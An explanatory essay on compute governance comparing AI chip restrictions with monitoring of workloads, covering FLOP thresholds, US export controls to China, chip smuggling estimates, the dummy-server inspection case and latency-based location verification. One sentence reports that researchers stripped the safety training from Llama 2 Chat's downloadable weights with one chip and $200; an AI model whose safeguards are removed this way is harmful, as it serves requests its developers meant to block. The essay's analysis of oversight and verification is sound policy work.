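# Regulating AI chips and regulating what runs on them: why monitoring compute use is harder than restricting hardware

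## Chips, workloads and the two things a rule can target

Compute governance means regulating artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. "Compute" is the field's shorthand for computing power. The biggest AI models take so much calculation that only organisations with access to tens of thousands of specialised processors can build them, and those processors are expensive, scarce and hard to make. Governments can therefore control who gets the processors, or allow access and check what people do with them.

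People usually argue that controlling AI hardware is much easier than monitoring its use, because an inspector can count the machines in a room but can't tell by looking at them what they are calculating. How much easier it is, and whether monitoring use is hard or nearly impossible, depends on the type of hardware, what people run on it and who controls it.

### What is in an AI data centre

An AI chip is a high-performance processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplication and addition on huge tables of numbers. An ordinary processor works through a few instructions at a time, while an AI chip does thousands of multiplications at once. The standard example is Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 at about $34,000 apiece, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend are rivals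 to it. (Epoch AI is a research nonprofit that estimates how much AI hardware exists and who has it, since the companies disclose this only in scraps.)

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of these chips, which sit in cabinets called racks. One of Nvidia's standard racks holds 72 chips, stands a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in a conventional data centre, according to figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The racks also contain ordinary processors, storage and a dense network of cables and switches. A large job needs this network because it runs on thousands of chips at once, and they have to keep exchanging partial results. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, more than moving air can carry away. A liquid coolant therefore flows through metal plates on the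 chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it to large cooling units outside.

Those cooling units and the backup generators make the buildings fairly easy to spot from above. Epoch AI confirmed one Amazon data centre, in Madison County, by comparing satellite pictures of it with pictures of a known Amazon site in Indiana. So an outsider can often learn where a big data centre is and roughly how big it is, but it is harder to learn what goes on inside.

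### Training and inference

A workload is a job that someone runs on chips, such as training a model, answering users' questions or simulating the weather. The two most important AI workloads are training and inference.

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on its weights, of which a large model has hundreds of billions or more. Training adjusts the weights until the model is good at its task. For a language model, a single step of training goes like this. The chips run a batch of text through the network, layer after layer, and get a prediction of each next word. This is the forward pass. They compare the predictions with the words that really come next and boil the difference down to one number, the error L. In the backward pass they go through the layers in reverse order and calculate, for every weight w, how much the error would change if that weight changed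 slightly. In calculus this quantity is the derivative ∂L/∂w. Then comes the weight update, which moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. In its simplest form the rule is:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The chips then take the next batch and start again, and by the end of a large run they have worked through trillions of words.

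Inference runs a finished model to produce outputs. The weights stay fixed, so there is no backward pass or update. Inference is therefore roughly one part of a training step, the forward pass, run repeatedly, with each pass adding a word or part of a word to the answer. The same H100 can do both training and inference, and an operator can switch a group of chips between them by loading different software.

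### How to count the size of a run

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single multiplication or addition. Speed is FLOP per second, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes from beginning to end. Anyone who knows the hardware can work that out:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

A chip's utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that it achieves. It is always well below 100% in a large run, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

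Some legislators have set a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a legal duty or ban applies, at 10^26 FLOP. The H100's peak speed is 1,979 trillion FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, the figure that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses as its yardstick. With the more precise 16-bit numbers, the peak is about half that, or roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. Assuming 40% utilisation, each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of one chip's time, or about 2.9 million chip-days. That is nearly 8,000 years for one H100, or about 96 days for a cluster of 30,000.

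The 96-day estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Training in 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation would halve it to 48 days, although the run would still count as 10^26 FLOP. (The database behind Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* does not adjust for precision.) The highest estimate Our World in Data lists is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. On the original assumptions, that run would have taken those 30,000 H100s two and a half years. About half of the notable models in the same data have no compute estimate, and many of those are among the newest leading models.

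Now suppose that the owner of the 30,000 chips spends the 96 days answering users instead. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token (a word or part of a word) takes about 2 FLOP per weight for the forward pass, and training on a token takes about 4 more for the backward pass. For a model with a trillion weights, all used for every token, 10^26 FLOP is enough to train on about 17 trillion tokens or to generate about 50 trillion. At 1,000 tokens an answer, that is about 500 million answers a day. The real number would be lower, since memory speed often limits inference, but this is a plausible way to use the cluster.

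From outside, a data centre used for training would look the same as one used for inference. Both have the same chips, cooling units, generators and grid connection. Epoch AI, which studies these sites using satellite images and permits, says it often doesn't know for sure who is using the compute in a finished data centre. Telling training from inference requires either the operator's cooperation or measurements taken from much closer.

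### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The company that owns an AI chip is often not the company that uses it. The operator runs the data centre, and a tenant rents chips in it. A rule on AI may also need an outside verifier to check compliance, who might be a national regulator or an inspector under a treaty.

Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, shows the difference. It holds more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, enough to do the 10^26 FLOP run above in about ten days. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, used it to train and run its own models. In May 2026 a competitor, Anthropic, agreed to rent all of it and part of its sister site, Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month, according to Epoch AI. The chips in Colossus 1 kept the same location and owner, but a different company now decided what they computed.

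Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips of different makes into H100-equivalents so they can be added up, dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. One Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, though actual performance can differ. The world's chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were in operation if chips take three months to go from sale to service, or about 12 million if they take six.

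According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the total. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power rented abroad.

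The leading AI developers are a different list. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of them:

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% range | Main source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent, Google |
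| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its parent, SpaceX |

The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million chips, or 38% of those in operation if the total was 16 million. If the total was 12 million, the share is about half, though a slower rollout would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta. Epoch AI says the share is "probably" under half. The rest went to smaller AI developers, to companies running freely downloadable models, to image, video and biology models, and to the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

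These numbers are a year old, and the computing power that chip designers sell each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of all the AI computing power sold up to the end of 2025. The leading developers' share has probably changed too, because OpenAI and Anthropic were adding compute faster than the industry as a whole in 2025, and Epoch AI expected this to continue through 2026.

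### Possession and use

A chip restriction is a rule on who may make, buy, hold, move or rent AI chips. The clearest example is the US export control on advanced AI chips, which has limited what companies may sell to China since October 2022. To enforce it, officials have to find out where chips go and who ends up with them, but not what anyone computes with them.

Use monitoring means checking what computations people run on chips they already have. A treaty might let the owner of 30,000 H100s keep serving an existing model to the public but forbid training a new one. A verifier could know the building's address and every chip's serial number without knowing whether the owner was complying. A duty to report every training run above a compute threshold poses a milder version of the same problem, because the regulator needs some way to detect unreported runs.

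Proposals often include both. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 report by Girish Sastry and eighteen co-authors, suggested an international registry of AI chips and "privacy-preserving workload monitoring", according to a summary by the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The registry would record who has the chips, and the monitoring would cover how they are used.

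The main reason to monitor how chips are used, even though possession is much easier to check, is that knowing who has them reveals little about what they run. At 40% utilisation, the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 could carry out about 2,000 training runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year, or none if they were used only for work such as chatbots and advertising. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and development and inference in 2025, and gave research and development a larger share in 2024. Most of the research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than large training runs. Use is even less certain at the largest cloud companies, which rent chips to customers, supply their own AI laboratories and run AI features in their other products. Epoch AI has a good estimate of how many chips each of these companies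 owns, but its *AI Chip Owners* calls the ranking of those three uses "quite unclear to us".

The other reason is that chip restrictions are blunt. A government worried about new, more capable models may not object to a hospital using an existing one, or to a weather service, but a limit on chips affects them all. Sastry and co-authors wanted rules to exempt small-scale computing and non-AI computing. A registry can exempt small-scale computing by setting a minimum number of chips. But to exempt a large cluster that isn't used for AI, somebody has to know what it is running.

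## The argument that hardware is easier to regulate than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the report in which Sastry and co-authors proposed the chip registry, makes the argument most fully. It gives four reasons why a government can regulate AI chips. Chips are detectable, because a big cluster is hard to hide. They are excludable, which means whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. They are also quantifiable, and only a handful of companies can make them.

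All this matters only if AI developers need a lot of chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, which repeats the four properties, puts that premise first, reporting that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months for a decade.

Sastry and co-authors scored computing power against the other ingredients of an AI model, and against the finished model:

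| | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These scores are the authors' judgement, and hard cases show where they hold.

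### Can an outsider find it?

Nvidia sells H100s in boxes of eight, and each box draws 10.2 kilowatts, according to Sastry and co-authors. The 30,000 H100s in the earlier example therefore draw about 38 megawatts without cooling, as much as tens of thousands of American homes.

Software has no such footprint. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes per weight, is a two-terabyte file that fits on one hard drive and takes about 27 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. The company that owns the file might notice two terabytes leaving its network, but a regulator wouldn't.

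Chips are this conspicuous only when many of them are running together. A single chip is as easy to hide as any other piece of electronics, and it is harder to catch at a border than uranium because it isn't radioactive. If somebody stores 1,000 H100s unplugged in a warehouse, they draw no power and give off no heat, so a satellite picture won't reveal them, but they also compute nothing. Once plugged in, they need about 1.3 megawatts, which could pass for an ordinary factory's consumption, but a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take them nearly eight years. To finish in 96 days, the owner needs all 30,000 chips and has to hide 38 megawatts, which may be possible. Some conventional data centres are underground, but in 2024 Sastry and co-authors knew of no underground AI supercomputer and expected that hiding one would add a lot to the cost.

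So detectability is a good premise for large training runs and a poor one for small clusters.

### Can anyone take it away?

Whoever has a chip can cut off its users by unplugging it. And if one person is using a chip's full capacity, nobody else can use it at the same time. Neither is true of an algorithm. Once people have downloaded a paper describing one, deleting the original doesn't remove their copies, which they can pass on for free. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm that became one of the most widely used in the world.

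Governments therefore can't control a published algorithm, but they may be able to control the computing power needed to use it on a large scale. Anyone can learn from a textbook how to train a language model. Training one with 10^26 FLOP, however, takes 2.9 million chip-days, which would cost about $390 million at $5.60 per H100 per hour, the 2023 cloud price that Sastry and co-authors used.

A stolen file of weights is a much harder case, because the thief doesn't have to train the model. Running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, less than one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Sastry and co-authors compare training a model to enriching uranium, but admit that the comparison fails here. A country that gets hold of a bomb design still has to enrich the uranium, while someone with the weights already has the product of the expensive step and can copy it for free. Restricting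 chips only limits how many copies the thief can run at once.

Alec Muffett, a security engineer, thinks there is little point in developers trying to keep model weights from leaking. In *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, he compares it to the failed attempts to control the source code of the Unix operating system, cryptography, and copied music and films. The comparison with music seems too pessimistic, because record companies had to give every customer a copy. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can keep the weights on its own servers, although one successful theft would be enough to leak them.

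### Can anyone measure it?

An inspector can check whether a cluster exceeds a hardware threshold by counting its chips and looking up their speed. In 2023 a US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. The same order set a threshold of 10^26 operations for a single training run. An inspector can't tell from a chip count whether a company has crossed that threshold, only how quickly it could.

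The text of a program has no comparable unit. Ten lines of code can do the same job as a thousand, and a programmer can rename, reorder or rewrite all of them without changing the result. A regulator who banned a program would have to recognise every rewritten version of it, and no method can do this reliably. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no general procedure can decide whether any given program has a particular behaviour, except in trivial cases.

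But disguising a training program by rewriting its code doesn't reduce the computation it needs. By the rule of thumb given earlier, training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for every token, however the code is written, although a better algorithm can reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. The lack of a natural unit is therefore much less of a problem for someone who can measure what the chips do than for someone who has to judge a program by its text.

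### Who can make it?

TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. TSMC depends on machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. By comparison, each product that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls for its possible use in weapons has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

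This concentration also makes the chips in the warehouse easier to track. Avital Balwit, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity for *Asterisk* in 2023, pointed out that fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make advanced AI chips, and that the chips have serial numbers that are fairly hard to remove when they leave the plant. If a registry started at the factory, an inspector could tell that 1,000 chips were missing without finding the warehouse.

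No such list of factories is possible for code, since anyone with a computer can write it. However, while chips will always be physical objects that draw power, their production may not stay concentrated in Taiwan. Sastry and co-authors warn that cutting China off from chips gives it a stronger reason to build its own supply chain.

### One check or many

Another premise, usually unstated, is that restricting chips requires a check when a chip changes hands, while monitoring their use requires checks for as long as the chip works. In the registry that Balwit describes, someone updates a chip's entry when the chip gets a new owner, breaks or is retired. That might happen a few times in the chip's life, but its workload can change several times in an afternoon.

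Suppose, for example, that chips stay in service for five years and that an inspector can tell only what they are running at the time of a visit. The 30,000 H100s need 96 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so the inspector has to visit at least every 96 days to be sure of catching one, or about 19 times in five years. Colossus 1 could finish the same run in about ten days, so it would need more than 180 visits. This schedule would work only if the operator were honest, because one who knew the dates could pause the run for the day and load a chatbot instead. To prevent that, the visits would have to be unannounced, or the chips would have to keep records that the operator couldn't fake.

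This contrast is slightly overstated, because a chip registry needs repeat inspections too. Chips can leave a registered building after the sale, and smuggling and rental both evade a check made only at the point of sale. But occasional inspections are more informative for chips than for workloads, because a chip that was in Memphis last month is probably still there, while an inspector can infer little about today's workload from last month's.

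Mistakes in restricting sales also have different consequences from mistakes in monitoring use. If officials wrongly approve a sale, the buyer has the chips for years. A verifier who misses one training run may catch the next, but the operator will already have the weights from the first, and nothing done to the chips can take them back.

In principle, a government could make a one-time check ongoing by building the rule into the chip. Sastry and co-authors describe a chip that would stop working or slow down unless a regulator kept renewing its digital licence, whoever owned it. They call this whole family of ideas "highly speculative".

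### What happened when the US controlled code

The best-documented attempt to control software is the US restriction on exporting encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Export controls on software and data have generally done far worse than those on physical goods, according to Sherman (2026) in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, and the controls on encryption also did poorly.

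Until 1996, the US government classed encryption products as munitions. It usually refused export licences for software with keys longer than 40 bits, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015). Regulators did have a natural unit here, the length of the key in bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, few enough for the National Security Agency to try them all. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find as a 40-bit key.

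US export controls on encryption software ran into trouble because code is easy to copy, not because of any problem with measurement. In 1994 an engineer, Phil Karn, asked the State Department whether he could export the textbook *Applied Cryptography* and a floppy disk of the source code printed in it. The department said he could export the book but not the disk, although anyone abroad could type the code from the book into a computer. The Justice Department investigated Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, for three years because foreigners had obtained it, although it had been uploaded only to American sites.

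Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student, had described an encryption method in a mathematical paper, a computer program and English instructions restating the program. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three, and exempted the paper only after he sued. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three judges held that the licensing rules for source code violated the First Amendment, because they let officials decide in advance what people could publish, with almost unlimited discretion and few safeguards. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but by then the government had announced that it would drop most of the rules. In 2000 another appeals court ruled for Peter Junger, a law professor in a similar dispute, as *Restricting dangerous research* recounts.

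These rulings might not protect model weights. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning relied on people writing source code for other people to read, and people don't read a trillion model weights. The court also stressed that not all software is expression, as Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* notes.

Foreign competition probably weakened the controls more than the courts did. By June 1999, more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries were making or distributing encryption products, and researchers at George Washington University found these products about as good as American ones. The Clinton administration had been loosening the rules since 1996, and in September 1999 it announced that it would end nearly all restrictions on retail products.

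The controls did have an effect while they lasted. Apple, Microsoft and Lotus sold weakened versions abroad, and some smaller companies couldn't afford to make two versions, so their American customers got the weak one as well. Kehl and colleagues wrote this history while arguing against new limits on encryption, and they say little in favor of the delay the controls caused. But the controls mostly delayed companies that obeyed the law and were easy to find.

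The government also tried to control encryption through hardware. In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government kept a copy of every key. Privacy groups, engineers and companies all opposed it, and in 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw that ended the project. A rule built into a chip does little if people can do the same job on another chip, and any personal computer could encrypt a message.

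### Software that needs a data centre

Large AI models differ from encryption in this respect. People can copy software for free, write it anywhere and disguise it, and this includes the program that trains a large AI model. But a training run of 10^26 FLOP also occupies tens of thousands of scarce chips for weeks or months, in a building whose address a regulator can know.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, made this argument to a Canadian House of Commons committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca. He said people used to think AI couldn't be regulated because it was software that anyone could write on a laptop in a garage, but the leading systems now cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and need very specialised hardware.

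Balwit calculated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would have taken about 10,000 MacBook Pros one month, and considered that infeasible. A training run of 10^26 FLOP is about 300 times larger, so it would take some 3 million laptops a month, even ignoring the time they would lose sending partial results to each other over slow connections.

But Krueger's point applies only to making the most capable models. It doesn't extend to running or modifying them, which can take much less hardware. According to Sastry and co-authors, researchers used one chip and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights anyone could download.

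US export rules have taken a similar approach. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule of January 2025 proposed to extend export controls from chips to model weights, as Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes. It covered only certain closed models and exempted models with published weights, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The Trump administration dropped the rule later that year.

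On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that were still on the company's servers. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone (Cody, 2026, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*). The department lifted the controls less than three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards, and users began to regain access on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

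Cody takes the reversal as a sign that such a restriction can't last while similar models are available elsewhere. That may be right, but the order did work in a crude way. A single letter to one company made two models unavailable everywhere, which would have been impossible if the weights had been public. However, the government couldn't get the distinction it had asked for between American and non-American users.

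Monitoring compute use is an attempt to draw finer distinctions of this kind about the work chips do. It is worth proposing because large workloads depend on hardware that a government can find. But Sastry and co-authors thought in 2024 that monitoring workloads with the techniques then available would probably be too intrusive for countries to accept from one another. Krueger went further, telling the Canadian committee that the most robust way to stop the development of more powerful AI is to stop making the chips, and that technical verification would be more complicated and less robust.

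### The danger of an easy target

Some people find it alarming that hardware is easy to control. The newsletter From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, a hostile review of the report by Sastry and co-authors, agrees with the report that restricting hardware is far easier, in practice and in law, than restricting data, research or trained models. But it argues that a state rarely demands meticulous records of something and then leaves it alone, so a chip registry would lead to control over what people do with the chips. It adds that controlling published software would take far more surveillance and force than controlling hardware.

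Sastry and co-authors concede much of this. They warn that companies could capture the regulator, that a government could use its power over computing to suppress dissent, and that attackers could hijack a remote off-switch. The main safeguard they propose is narrow rules. In 2022, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips made, so a rule confined to them would leave nearly all computing unaffected.

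That is a good answer to the objection that compute governance means monitoring everyone's laptop, but a weaker answer to concerns about overreach, because a later government can widen a narrow rule. AI chips are also a bigger part of the economy than they were in 2022. The June order did not depend on a chip registry, but it shows how many people a government can cut off by instructing one company.

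The newsletter's author would, in theory, accept one compromise, a neutral cap on computing power. Because FLOP are an objective measure, a cap could treat every company alike, whereas a licensing office might favour the big ones. But the author doubts that politicians would keep the cap neutral. A cap on the FLOP in a training run would also be harder to enforce than a cap on the number of chips a company owns, because a government can count chips but would have to monitor their use to measure FLOP.

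## How well restricting chips has worked

The US controls on selling AI chips to China are the longest test so far of the idea that hardware is easy to regulate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, issued the first rule in October 2022 and has revised it several times since. The controls have probably made AI chips scarcer in China. But smugglers seem to have got hundreds of thousands of chips past the controls, and Chinese companies legally rent many more abroad.

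### Where to draw the line

The 2022 rule restricted a chip if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS now calls the score total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 does 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. With 16-bit numbers it runs at half the speed, but each number has twice as many bits, so its TPP stays the same. Sellers needed a licence for any chip over both thresholds, and BIS reviewed applications for China under a "presumption of denial", which meant it would nearly always refuse them.

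Nvidia soon brought out the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. They calculated as fast as the A100 and H100, but Nvidia had cut their connection speed to 400 gigabytes per second, which made them legal. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, so the rule covered both chips, and added a test of TPP per square millimetre of silicon to stop people joining many small chips instead. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, just under a new limit of 2,400. The H20 calculated slowly but still ran models well, because it had fast memory and memory speed often limits inference. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue.

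| Chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB/s) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Legal until April 2025, then under licence |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 1,800 | Presumption of denial |

Inspectors can easily check chips against a numerical limit because chips can be measured, but this helps less than it might seem because designers can aim just below the limit.

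The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended the chip controls to most of the world and also covered some model weights. It let close allies buy chips almost freely and gave most other countries, including Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, a default cap of 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule.

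That December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the US government got a 25% fee, as JD Supra recounts. The rule that followed, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not. To get a licence, the exporter has to show, among other things, that:

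- its shipments of the chip to China will be at most half of what it has shipped to customers in the US;
- an independent American laboratory will check the chips' performance before export, though it may test a sample from each batch;
- the buyer screens its own customers, to keep barred parties from using the chips remotely.

The exporter also has to list any remote users who are located in, or whose parent company is located in, China, Russia, Iran or a few other places. A laboratory can verify the chips' performance before they ship, but it is much harder to establish who will be logging in to them a year later, and BIS depends heavily on what the buyer tells the exporter. According to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026), the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a firm whose Beijing office looked vacant and whose owners had links to a fund on the department's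 blacklist.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that hardly anyone who fears chip regulation noticed these conditions. The conditions have also affected fewer chips than one might expect. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. For the H200, at least, the main obstacle now seems to be the Chinese government.

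### How many chips smugglers have moved

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips to China, and noted that one of the company's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. In *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, Caro (2026) compares the two statements and argues that Nvidia's business never required it to know where its chips ended up.

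It is hard to know how well restricting chips has worked. A chip may pass from Nvidia to a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. Researchers have used several methods to estimate how many chips have been diverted.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated the number for 2024 alone at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. It used a probabilistic model, which takes a range of plausible values for each uncertain quantity and calculates the range of totals they imply. One source of data was sellers' advertisements. Those that mentioned stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable.

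Epoch AI made a later estimate, in April 2026, of the chips smuggled into China through the end of 2025. It started with the diverted or missing chips reported in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then allowed for undetected smuggling. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese owners had about 1.12 million through legal purchases and domestic production, according to Epoch AI ownership data cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Smugglers therefore supplied more than a third of the AI computing power inside China on the median estimate, and most of it at the top of the range.

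Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records of the same trade in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $34,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion gap is equivalent to about 94,000 H100s. This is weaker evidence than an indictment, because customs figures can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods only passing through a country, but it doesn't depend on anyone having been caught.

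I would not lean on any of the medians.

All of them leave unknown how much smuggling has gone undetected. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compares smuggling to an iceberg and says it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% is under water (interview in Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*).

Whether the leak means the controls failed depends on their aim. The leaked chips were equivalent to 660,000 H100s, about 3% of the world's stock, so they did little to close the overall gap between China and the United States. But a leak that size would seriously undermine a treaty banning training runs of 10^26 FLOP, because 30,000 H100s can finish one in 96 days, and the leak was 22 times that many.

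### The dummy servers

The Super Micro case shows how smugglers can beat an inspection. Super Micro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the company, including a co-founder, with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to Grunewald, a Bangkok firm called OBON reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of the servers.

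According to the indictment, as recounted in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the real servers had already gone to China when inspectors came. In their place, the defendants allegedly set out non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one of the men posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. The trick wasn't new. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee in 2025 cited a December 2024 report that smugglers were copying serial numbers onto other servers when they heard an inspection was coming.

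Inspectors therefore can't reliably count chips by reading their stickers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend switching on a sample and making each chip prove its identity with the secret key in its hardware, which a replica can't do. Estimating the chips' power needs might have raised suspicion even earlier. At $34,000 a chip, $2.5 billion buys about 74,000 chips, which need some 94 megawatts before cooling. Grunewald notes that all the data centres in Thailand together have only a few hundred megawatts. Large clusters' physical footprint makes them easy to find and makes false claims about them easy to check, but someone has to check, and BIS is short of money and modern technology.

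### Finding a chip by the speed of light

Location verification would let a regulator check where a chip is without sending an inspector. A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip answered and measures how long the reply took.

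Nothing travels faster than light, and light in a glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Since the signal has to go there and back:

maximum distance = (reply time − time the chip needs to sign) × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a signed reply from a chip after 5 milliseconds. If the signal travelled by fibre, the chip is within 500 kilometres, even if signing took no time. The chip can't be in China, because the Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds by fibre, or 13 by radio, which travels faster.

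A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because the chip might be far away, the network might be busy, or the owner might be delaying the signal on purpose. An owner can add delay but can't remove it, so the test can show that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that using several servers narrows down the location further, because the chip must lie where the circles around them overlap.

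The circles are wide because every millisecond of unexplained delay adds 100 kilometres to the radius. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the method relatively imprecise. That hardly matters in Singapore, but Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a chip that replies to a server in Hanoi in 2 milliseconds could be in Vietnam or China. GPS is far more precise but easier to fake, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips*.

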